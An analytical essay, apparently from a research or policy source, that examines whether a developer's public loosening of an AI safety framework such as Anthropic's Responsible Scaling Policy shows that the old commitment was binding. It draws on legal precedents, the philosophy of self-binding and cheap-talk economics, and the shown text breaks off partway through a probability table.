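# Formal public revision as evidence that an AI safety commitment was binding

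## Safety frameworks and how developers amend them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous model capabilities call for which safeguards and what follows if those safeguards are missing. Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, though California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. Each company writes its own framework and can amend it, and several have amended theirs to require less than before. Observers disagree about what to conclude from such amendments.

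The best-known case dates from February 2026, when Anthropic published a new version of its framework without its earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The year before, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had described the whole document as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and some lost trust in the company when it was removed. Williams and Freund were less concerned than others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they also believed the promise had raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards. The deletion can therefore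 be read as the loss of a real constraint or as the removal of words that would never have constrained anyone.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such documents against risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. They argue that a good framework centers on an if-then rule that when a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. A developer that cannot meet this requirement should, in their view, pause. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the RSP's third version, says it chose the conditional form to deal with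 risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly.

A single commitment is enough to show the mechanism. In the RSP's first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, belonged to ASL-2. The next tier, ASL-3, had a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers the commitment once a model reaches it. A model could cross the threshold by substantially increasing the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could also cross the threshold by scoring 50% on a list of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to replicate itself.

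The required safeguard was mainly security. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and states could steal them only at significant expense. If that security was not ready, training had to stop. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

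Testing takes time, so a model in training could pass the danger threshold between two tests. To prevent this, Anthropic aimed to set a warning threshold at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. It measured training in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning threshold at one test would therefore still be below the danger threshold at the next, by a factor of 1.5.

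If a test suggested that a model might be close to the threshold, Anthropic could activate its ASL-3 security and continue training, provided that security was already built. Otherwise it had to pause and work out whether this was a false alarm. If it was, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had both defined the next safety level in the policy and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them.

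In two of these branches, the developer must amend the policy before it can resume training. Some rewriting was therefore part of keeping the clause, so the developer's choice was not simply between keeping it and rewriting it.

The commitments also depend on the developer deciding that its model has reached the threshold. This has been harder than the first RSP suggests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them. In biology, for instance, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either.

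Outside reviewers and a developer can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days after that review, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed in current models. A developer therefore has considerable discretion in judging whether it has met a threshold, even without changing the wording of a clause.

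### Who can amend a framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed for amendments from the start. In 2023, Anthropic described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints", and later in the same document wrote that its testing protocol, like the rest of the policy, "can and likely will be amended".

Under Anthropic's original procedure, the board of directors approves a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, and the company records the change in the document before implementing it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has much the same arrangement. It adds that proposals come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the policy. The Trust has a right to be consulted but no veto, and no regulator or other outsider has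 to agree. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Some other developers disclose less about who decides. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

The power to amend a framework differs from an escape clause, which is a provision inside the framework that lets the developer lower its requirements under stated conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a narrow escape clause. The company said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. Williams and Freund recount that the company broadened the clause in the second version to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of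 Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Outsiders can check whether the conditions of an escape clause were met, but the power to amend has no conditions beyond the procedure. The closest thing to a limit on the content of amendments applies to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic introduced in 2026 and describes as nonbinding. In it, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic also keeps the old wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully modified in an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

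Between September 2023 and July 2026 the RSP went through nine versions, five of them in the last five months of that period. The table lists only some of the changes from the changelog that Anthropic appends to the policy.

| Version | In force from | Among the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First text |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three; early signs of self-replication now a prompt for further tests, and no longer an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards |
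| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; end of the promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no more lists of required controls for future ASLs |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for the automated-research threshold |
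| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Further rewording of the automated-research threshold; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; duty to disclose redactions |

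Not every amendment loosens a framework. In version 3.2 Anthropic gave the Trust a new power, and version 3.4 tightens some parts of the policy and loosens others. But some changes do weaken the policy, and the timing of a few is suggestive. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. When it lengthened the testing interval in version 2.0, it also admitted on its RSP updates page that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late under the old rule. Anthropic said it made the change because the shorter interval encouraged rushed tests, which may well be true.

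How closely outsiders can follow these revisions depends on the developer's records. A changelog lists or describes what changed between versions, while a redline marks every change in the text itself. The difference matters because a changelog is the developer's own description of its changes. By May 2026 Anthropic had posted redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the largest revisions, though a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read. The changelog entry for 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement. Anthropic's web page presents the main edits in version 3.1 as clarifications that do not significantly change the substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says much the same but acknowledges that the new wording of the automated-research threshold involves "some substantive changes".

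### When a clause becomes inconvenient

If tests show that a model has passed the threshold, the required security is months away, and a competitor is about to release something better, the developer has four options. It can comply by stopping until the security is ready. It can ignore the clause and continue training without changing the text. It can keep the text but interpret it as not applying to this case. Or it can amend the clause and continue under the new wording.

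Using an escape clause counts as compliance on this scheme, since the text allows it, but stretching the clause's conditions to fit the developer's own case counts as reinterpretation. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Under Anthropic's current RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies, helps to propose amendments, and is one of the recipients of staff reports of noncompliance. A reinterpretation could therefore easily be mistaken for routine administration.

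A loosely worded commitment can be difficult to breach, which leaves the developer little reason to amend it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development.

Developers can amend a framework openly, by publishing the change and identifying it as one, or silently, by publishing new text without identifying the altered clause in their account of the revision. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that a commitment to external testing of safeguards was missing from the August version. They complain that revisions of this kind came without changelogs or reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish adaptation from weakening.

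Remarks by several authors together form an argument that openly amending a clause is evidence that the old clause was binding, because a developer that did not mean to keep it would have ignored it rather than change it publicly. The main rival reading is that the developer amends to protect itself, since acting against the existing text would invite an accusation of breach that loosening the text first avoids.

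## What it means for a commitment its author can amend to be binding

The classic argument that a rule cannot bind someone who can repeal it comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, is not subject to them. A sovereign can free himself whenever he pleases by repealing any law that troubles him, and Hobbes thought that anyone who can be free whenever he pleases is free already. He then extended the point beyond sovereigns, writing that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

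Critics on internet forums have made much the same objection to safety frameworks, arguing that a developer has not promised to pause if it can change the promise at any time. One forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, asks what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny.

Philosophers disagree about Hobbes's step from "can be free when he likes" to "is free now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* illustrates the puzzle with a $5 debt. A lender can waive the debt, so someone who owed himself $5 could presumably do the same, which makes the obligation look "like a prison with an open gate". Muñoz replies in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that people can release themselves from obligations. If Muñoz is right, a person may have a real obligation until he releases himself from it.

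Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted that nobody can bind himself. But according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he reasoned that each citizen can owe duties to the sovereign because he is only a part of it, although the sovereign as a whole cannot owe duties to itself. A company also consists of many people. Neither an engineer at Anthropic nor the chief executive can release themselves from the RSP, since the board has to approve any change. So a framework could bind everyone who works at a developer and still leave the developer as a whole unbound, like Hobbes's sovereign.

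### Five senses of "binding"

Much of the disagreement over amended frameworks comes from the word "binding", which people use in at least five senses.

A clause is legally enforceable if an outside body, such as a court or regulator, can order the developer to follow it or penalise the developer for breaking it. Safety frameworks are now enforceable only to the extent that later statutes make them so.

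A clause is in force until amended if the developer treats the current text as its rule until it has completed the set procedure for changing it. If the board is going to loosen a clause on Tuesday, a developer that does on Monday what the old clause forbids has breached it, even if everybody already knows how the board will vote. A clause can be binding in this sense however often the developer amends it. Anthropic could therefore call its 2023 requirements binding and also say that it would probably amend them, without contradicting itself.

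A clause is costly to keep if it rules out something the developer would otherwise want to do. The cost is the value of the developer's best option without the clause, minus the value of its best option among those the clause allows. It can never be negative, because the clause only removes options. Suppose a clause forbids a developer to release a new model until it has finished certain security work, and the developer has three options:

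| Option | Value to the developer | Does the clause allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release the new model now | $100 million | No |
| Finish the security work and release in six months | $70 million | Yes |
| Release a weaker model now | $60 million | Yes |

The cost of keeping this clause can change from year to year even if its wording doesn't. Without the clause, the developer would release now and gain $100 million. With it, the developer's best option is to wait and gain $70 million, so keeping the clause costs $30 million. If the security work were already complete, the clause would allow an immediate release and cost nothing.

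The power to amend limits how much the clause can cost the developer. If an amendment costs $5 million in staff time and lost reputation, the developer can amend, release immediately and come out with $95 million, which beats waiting. It then loses $5 million to the clause instead of $30 million. Leaving aside the option of ignoring the clause, the most a developer can lose is the smaller of the cost of keeping it and the cost of amending it. Hobbes's argument is the special case in which the sovereign loses nothing by repealing a law, so no law can make him worse off. But if an amendment cost this developer more than $30 million, it would do better to wait, even though it could amend.

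A clause shapes work inside the company if staff do something because of it that they would not otherwise have done. It can do this without forbidding anything the company wants to do. A developer might, for example, hire security engineers two years early because it knows the clause is coming into play. This makes the cost to keep a poor guide to whether a clause has had any effect. If the engineers finish in time, the clause stands in nobody's way on the day of release and appears to cost nothing, although it is the reason the security exists. (The engineers' salaries are a cost too, but an earlier one.)

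A clause is durable if the developer leaves it in place and follows it even when doing so requires a large sacrifice. If a clause has never required one, its durability is untested.

Most people who took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding probably thought that meant it would last. A developer that has to pause because its safeguards are not ready will nearly always lose a lot by doing so. A promise that lasts only while the developer has little to lose by pausing is of very little use to anyone relying on it, even if the company follows it scrupulously until it amends it.

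### Rules that hold until repealed

Lawyers use the second sense to reply to Hobbes. A legislature that can repeal any of its laws may still have to obey a law about how to repeal them. Such rules are called manner-and-form rules because they govern how a legislature must pass a law but not the law's content.

The best-known case comes from Australia, where in 1929 the parliament of New South Wales added section 7A to the state's constitution to protect its upper house, the Legislative Council. Section 7A barred any bill to abolish the Council from being presented for royal assent until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. The same rule applied to any bill to repeal section 7A itself. The following year, a newly elected parliament passed one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, without holding a referendum on either. Members of the Council sued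 to stop the bills.

They won by three judges to two in the High Court of Australia, in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931). The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, upheld the decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). It held that the parliament could repeal section 7A, but only in the way that section 7A prescribed. Contrary to Hobbes's argument, the parliament had the power to free itself from the rule but would still have acted unlawfully by behaving as if it had already done so.

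A defender of Hobbes can fairly reply, though, that the parliament of New South Wales was not sovereign. The Privy Council rested its decision on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865, which allowed colonial legislatures to make laws about their own powers only if they passed those laws in the manner and form that existing law required. The duty to hold a referendum therefore came from a higher authority. Justice Dixon, one of the majority in the High Court of Australia, wrote that if a legislature kept its full power over its own powers, "no formal repeal is necessary", because it could pass a new law inconsistent with the old restriction.

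Dixon agreed with Hobbes only in part. He imagined the British Parliament, which had no legislature above it, passing an act that required a referendum before its own repeal. The act would remain law until the monarch assented to its repeal, and a court asked before then would have to declare it unlawful to present the repealing bill for assent without the referendum. If the monarch assented anyway, he thought, the courts would have to decide separately whether the repeal was valid. On this view, even a sovereign legislature has some obligation before repeal, provided that someone goes to court before the monarch assents.

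Peter Suber, a philosopher of law, asks in *The Dilemma* whether the rules for changing laws can also govern changes to themselves. In practice, how much a manner-and-form rule achieves can depend partly on whether its drafters remembered to say that it does. Justice Starke, another of the majority in *Trethowan*, quoted a scholar's account of a 1908 example from Queensland. The law there required a two-thirds majority in the upper house for any change to that house's constitution, but the requirement did not cover its own repeal, so the legislature got around it by repealing it.

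Whether such a commitment is binding also depends on the judges. Western Australia has a rule that bills changing its system of electoral distribution need an absolute majority in each house (more than half of all members, not just of those voting). Johnston recounts in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet* that for 25 years the prevailing interpretation was that such manner-and-form rules did not significantly restrain the state's parliament. The High Court then departed from that interpretation and gave the electoral rule binding effect.

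Anthropic has made a version of the manner-and-form reply. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the publication Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can change it, a spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and pointed to its "defined process". The spokesperson quoted the RSP's sentence on amendments, which applies to changes "to this policy". Read literally, it also covers changes to the process itself, so it avoids the gap in the Queensland rule.

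This fairly answers the claim that an amendable policy is no commitment at all. It is a much weaker answer to the worry behind that claim, because the process does not require anyone outside the board to agree. The government of New South Wales, by contrast, needed to win a referendum and could not be sure of doing so. The RSP's amendment procedure also has no equivalent of the 1865 Act above it. Apart from any duties that newer statutes impose, whether a clause stays in force until amended depends on the directors and staff treating the procedure as compulsory.

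### Promises with an exit

Contract lawyers deal with a similar problem when someone makes a promise but keeps a way out. They call a promise illusory if its words do not limit what the promisor may do. The standard example is "I will do this later, if I still want to when the time comes," which is illusory because nobody could break it. But a promise is not illusory merely because the promisor has some control over when it ends. An employer that may end a policy only after fair notice has accepted a small limit on what it can do.

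In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court applied this distinction to a company policy rather like a clause in a safety framework. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its ability to achieve its business plan. The company explained that this condition meant a serious financial situation and was not intended as an "easy out". Pacific Bell wrote the policy alone, much as AI developers write their frameworks.

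In January 1990 Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the policy might not last. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. It introduced a new layoff programme with severance pay, and better pensions for those who stayed. Sixty former managers later sued, eight of whom had not signed away their claims. Pacific Bell could have argued that business had become bad enough to meet the condition in the policy, but it told the court instead that it had a right to end the policy regardless. In the terms used for safety frameworks, it amended the policy rather than using an available escape clause.

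The California Supreme Court sided with the company by four votes to three. The majority held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if the policy has been in place for a reasonable time, the employer gives reasonable notice, and employees keep vested benefits such as pensions. It considered Pacific Bell's condition too vague to fix a definite duration. It also rejected the managers' argument that a policy the company could end this way was illusory, because the promise was "fully enforceable until terminated or modified" and the managers had received something of value, about six years of job security.

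Chief Justice George, writing for the three dissenters, thought that this defeated the promise's purpose. Pacific Bell had offered job security in good times, when its managers could easily have found other work, and withdrew it in harder times, when they most needed it. On the majority's view, he wrote, such a promise would be "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". He thought the condition was clear enough, since a large company knows whether its finances are in serious trouble, and Pacific Bell had conceded that the condition had not occurred. To end the policy, he thought, the company could exclude new employees from it or offer existing ones something in return for agreeing to give it up.

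Courts in several other states take the dissenters' side. Arizona courts let an employer change the terms only if the employee agrees and receives something in exchange, even where the handbook reserves the employer's right to amend it. They worried that an employer could otherwise change the terms and dismiss someone under the new ones on the same day. A Connecticut court pointed out that staying in the job does not show that an employee accepts the change, since an employee who quit would lose the same protection.

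The majority and the dissent can both be right if they are using "binding" differently. Pacific Bell's policy was legally enforceable until amended, but it was not durable, since the company dropped it when keeping it became inconvenient. The dissenters' underlying complaint is that a promise of job security is hardly worth having if it isn't durable, and critics of safety frameworks could say the same about a promise to pause. The case is useful for interpreting amendments because it shows that a policy can have force even though the company has the power to end it, and that ending it openly does not make it the kind of promise the managers thought they had.

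The legal rule itself is unlikely to carry over to AI developers. The managers gave Pacific Bell something in exchange for its promise by continuing to work there, whereas a member of the public who reads a safety framework has given the developer nothing. Staff who joined a developer partly because of its framework are closer to the managers' position, though a court might well not find a contract. The majority's emphasis on notice is still a useful comparison. Pacific Bell's managers had more than five months' formal notice, and a warning 21 months before that. Anthropic can publish a new version of the RSP on the day it takes effect. The less notice a developer has to give, the closer its promise comes to one it will keep only "if I still want to when the time comes".

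### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each loosen a security clause like the one in the example above. Each follows its own procedure and publishes the change.

Alder has a model ready to release tomorrow but has not finished the security work. The chief executive drafts a new clause after lunch, and the board approves it by phone. The company publishes the clause that evening and releases the model the next morning.

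Birch realises in January that the model it plans to release next winter will need security that the company cannot build in time. The security team wants to delay the model and the product team wants to change the clause. They argue all year while the old clause stays in place and the company plans around it. In December the board loosens the clause, and the model comes out on schedule.

Cedar's clause applies only to models far more capable than any the company has built. Cedar deletes the clause while tidying up the document.

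| Sense of "binding" | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally enforceable | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| In force until amended | Weak support | Fairly strong support | Very weak support |
| Costly to keep | Strong support | Strong support | No support |
| Shaping work inside the company | Slight evidence against | Strong support | No evidence |
| Durable | Strong evidence against | Evidence against | Weak evidence against |

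None of the amendments is evidence that a court would have enforced the old clause, since a developer can amend a text that has no legal effect.

All three developers changed the text before departing from it, which is some reason to think they regard their clauses as in force until amended. This reason is weak for Alder, because the procedure took only an afternoon, and a company that cared very little about its framework might do that much for appearances. Birch left an unwelcome clause in place for most of a year and planned around it, which is harder to explain if nobody there took the text seriously. Cedar never had occasion to breach its clause, so its amendment mainly shows that it keeps its documents in order.

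Alder's amendment is good evidence that the clause was expensive to keep, because the clause would have blocked a release the next morning. But Alder avoided that expense, which would have been $30 million if the figures in the earlier example apply. It gave up an afternoon of the directors' time and whatever reputation it lost. Birch gave up more, a year of senior people's attention, and would hardly have done so over a clause it expected to be no burden. Some of that year may have gone into deciding how to announce the change, however, which would be stronger evidence of Birch's concern for its reputation than of its concern for security. Cedar's clause had not burdened the company at all when it was amended.

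Birch's year of argument is also the best evidence of a clause shaping work inside a company, since people used the clause to make plans and defend budgets. Alder's unfinished security is slight evidence that its clause did not shape the work. If it had, the work would probably have been further along, although the team may have started from nothing and nearly finished.

Durability is different because all three amendments count against it. This follows from the definition, since loosening a clause ends the old version, which then cannot survive a later demanding test. Alder's clause failed its first such test. Birch's lasted through a year of pressure, which counts for something, but it was loosened before it had delayed any model. Cedar's was never tested, so its deletion is little evidence of how Cedar behaves under pressure, but the clause will be absent if a model ever reaches the threshold.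 An amendment that tightened a clause would not count against durability.

Alder and Birch argue that when a developer loosens a burdensome clause, the amendment is evidence that the clause was binding in the sense of being burdensome to keep, but also evidence that it was not binding in the sense of being durable. The more burdensome the clause had been, the stronger the evidence on both points. Anyone who cites an amendment as evidence that the old clause was binding therefore has to say which sense they mean.

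Alder and Birch might also publish identical changelogs, so outsiders could not tell from the new text and its date whether the change took an afternoon or a year. They would learn of a long process only if an insider described it, as Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky did when he remarked on how hard the RSP was to revise.

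## The argument that cheap talk would be ignored rather than amended

Karnofsky made that remark in reply to people who asked what commitments are for if a company can revise them whenever it likes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the version whose development he led, he wrote that he had started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it came out, and that the process had been long and effortful. He meant to correct the idea that revising the policy is easy, but his account also suggests that people at Anthropic cared about the old commitments, since replacing them would probably not have taken a year otherwise.

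Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, comes closest to the rest of the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wrote that officially breaking the commitments showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. He also thinks that a company pays a price for walking back a promise, even when it has a good reason. Neither writer concludes that the old commitments were binding, and Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic broke important promises. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction, which joins their remarks and supplies the missing steps:

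1. A clause without force costs a developer nothing to leave in place and nothing to break.
2. Amending a clause openly costs something, in staff time, board approval and public criticism.
3. Developers do not pay for nothing.
4. So a developer that amends a clause openly was escaping some cost that the clause imposed.

People who find this argument persuasive usually go further and conclude that the commitment had force. That inference needs its own defence, and so do the premises.

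### The price of amending

Version 3.0 of the RSP certainly did Anthropic some harm. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. He also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who said that staff were discussing something like the new policy by January 2025 and that many of them could see drafts at least three months before its release. The press still treated such changes as news in July, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Max Tegmark, whose institute surveys AI companies about safety, told Axios that more than half of them took part in the latest survey, after almost no interest at first, which he took as a sign that they care. A company that cares how outsiders see its safety record has something to lose by loosening its framework in public.

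Much of Anthropic's year may have gone into other things, though. Version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy and introduced new kinds of document, so the work on it is a poor measure of how hard it was to remove any single commitment. Revisions can also be routine. Williams and Freund list regular updates among Anthropic's commitments in the first RSP. When a revision is due anyway, loosening one more clause means drafting a few sentences and facing whatever criticism follows, a burden that could be close to nothing if few outsiders have noticed the clause.

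### The price of breaking a clause

The same criticism weakens the claim that breaking a clause without force has no consequences. If a developer publishes a promise it doesn't intend to keep and the public believes it, people will be angry when the developer breaks it. Mowshowitz thinks this anger was the RSP's enforcement mechanism. Breaking an insincere promise can therefore harm the developer, which may amend the promise first to avoid being accused of breaking it.

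The people who would object to an amendment are mostly the people who would object to a breach, so a developer can expect criticism for both or for neither, depending on whether those people are watching. The argument depends on a clause that a developer could break without criticism but could not amend without it. Such clauses exist mainly where outsiders cannot see a breach. A company that skipped an internal security check would probably get away with it, whereas anyone can read a published change to the rule about security checks. If the company publishes the change anyway, that is fairly good evidence that somebody inside cared about the rule. The argument is much weaker for a promise not to release a model, because everyone would notice the release.

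### Cheap talk that people revise

Economists use "cheap talk" in a narrower sense that doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs. These messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, but they can have a large indirect effect because listeners act on their beliefs.

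The main example in "Cheap Talk" (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) is Sally, who knows how able she is, and Rayco, a company deciding whether to give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her, since she has nothing to gain by lying. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from what she says. In the first case, Sally would also want to correct her statement if her ability changed, even though it never bound her to anything, because Rayco would otherwise give her the wrong job.

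Few speakers are as frank as Sally in the first case or as unreliable as in the second. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. They showed that in equilibrium such a speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem.)

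A small version of this model shows how it applies to safety frameworks. Suppose a developer's caution is a number between 0 and 1, and readers initially think every value equally likely. Readers want to judge the number accurately. The developer wants to seem 0.1 more cautious than it is, but no more, because a more exaggerated reputation would put off customers. It can publish a strict text or a flexible one, and neither costs it anything or binds it.

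There is an equilibrium in which developers with caution below 0.3 publish the flexible text and the others publish the strict one. Readers who know this will estimate a flexible developer's caution at 0.15 and a strict developer's at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the texts. Less cautious developers do better with the flexible text and more cautious ones with the strict text, so the readers' expectations are correct. More generally, if developers want to seem more cautious than they are by an amount *b*, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*.

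Now suppose the developer and its readers start afresh each year. A developer with caution of 0.5 publishes the strict text. The next year, competition pushes its caution down to 0.2, and it would like readers to believe 0.3. Readers infer 0.15 from the flexible text and 0.65 from the strict one, so the developer switches to the flexible text, openly amending a framework that never constrained it. If its caution had fallen only to 0.4, it would have kept the strict text. If amending the text were modestly burdensome, such revisions would be rarer but would still occur.

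If the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, there is no dividing line between 0 and 1. Readers then ignore both texts, and the developer has no reason to replace one with the other. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. An open amendment that has some downside for the developer is good evidence against babbling but not much evidence against informative cheap talk, because a speaker revises that too whenever circumstances change enough.

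A safety framework also states what a developer intends to do, and Farrell and Rabin have two further tests for statements of intention. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. A promise to pause does badly on the first test because a developer that did not mean to pause could still gain from being believed. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. The promise does badly on the second test because being believed gives a developer little reason to pause, unless its rivals respond by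 pausing too or it expects to suffer for breaking the promise.

A public loosening of the promise is more credible than the promise was, because a developer has little reason to pretend to be less cautious than it is, at least in front of people who want it to be cautious. Readers should therefore usually believe the new text. But the new text is mainly evidence of what the developer plans to do now, and much weaker evidence of whether the old text ever constrained it.

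### From a cost to a commitment with force

Developers generally don't go to the trouble of amending a commitment without a reason, but the reason need not be that the commitment was binding. It may be honesty. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about how Anthropic decides whether a model is safe enough. If the company was already relying on whatever arguments seemed reasonable to it, he would rather it admitted this. A developer that amends for this reason is making its text accurate, and the clause had stopped constraining it before the amendment. Since a less scrupulous developer would leave the same clause in place, an open amendment may be better evidence of the developer's honesty than of the clause's force.

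Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that leaving the clause in place had some drawback for the developer, which may come from outside pressure. A commenter under Karnofsky's post points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, and Stelling and colleagues note that legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference. A developer might ignore one of its clauses for two years and then loosen it a week before such a law takes effect. That amendment would be evidence that the developer takes the statute seriously, but not that it had taken its own promise seriously. This explanation is somewhat less plausible for the RSP, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund mention.

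A developer can also amend a commitment to gain something. Several commenters under Karnofsky's post suggest that Anthropic's expected stock market flotation may influence its positions. In the earlier example, a clause could cost a developer $30 million by delaying a release, and an amendment cost $5 million. Suppose the developer knows that it would never wait, but investors think there is a one in four chance that it would, so they value the company at $7.5 million less than they would without the clause. By deleting the clause, the developer recovers the $7.5 million, pays $5 million for the amendment and comes out $2.5 million ahead. The clause did cost the developer money, but only because investors had misjudged what it would do.

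Rivals are another possible audience. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI company weakens its safety standards, its competitors have a market incentive to do the same. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse. A developer that wanted looser standards across the industry, perhaps so that its own would not stand out, might therefore gain by amending first.

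People who cite an amendment as evidence that a promise was binding usually want to show that the promise affected the developer's conduct. A penalty imposed by a statute or by mistaken investors doesn't show that.

### How much an amendment should change someone's mind

Since neither side can prove its reading from the amendment alone, it helps to put the argument in terms of probability. The question is how much more likely an open amendment is if the clause had force than if it had none. Here "force" means that the clause changed what the developer did. By Bayes' rule,

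odds of force after the amendment = odds of force before it × P(open amendment given force) / P(open amendment given no force).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table below starts from even odds and uses illustrative probabilities, all for amendments that loosen the same clause over the same period. The final column gives the probability that the clause has force if no open amendment occurs.

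| P(open amendment given force) | P(open amendment given no force) | Probability of force after an amendment | Probability of force without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% | 56% |

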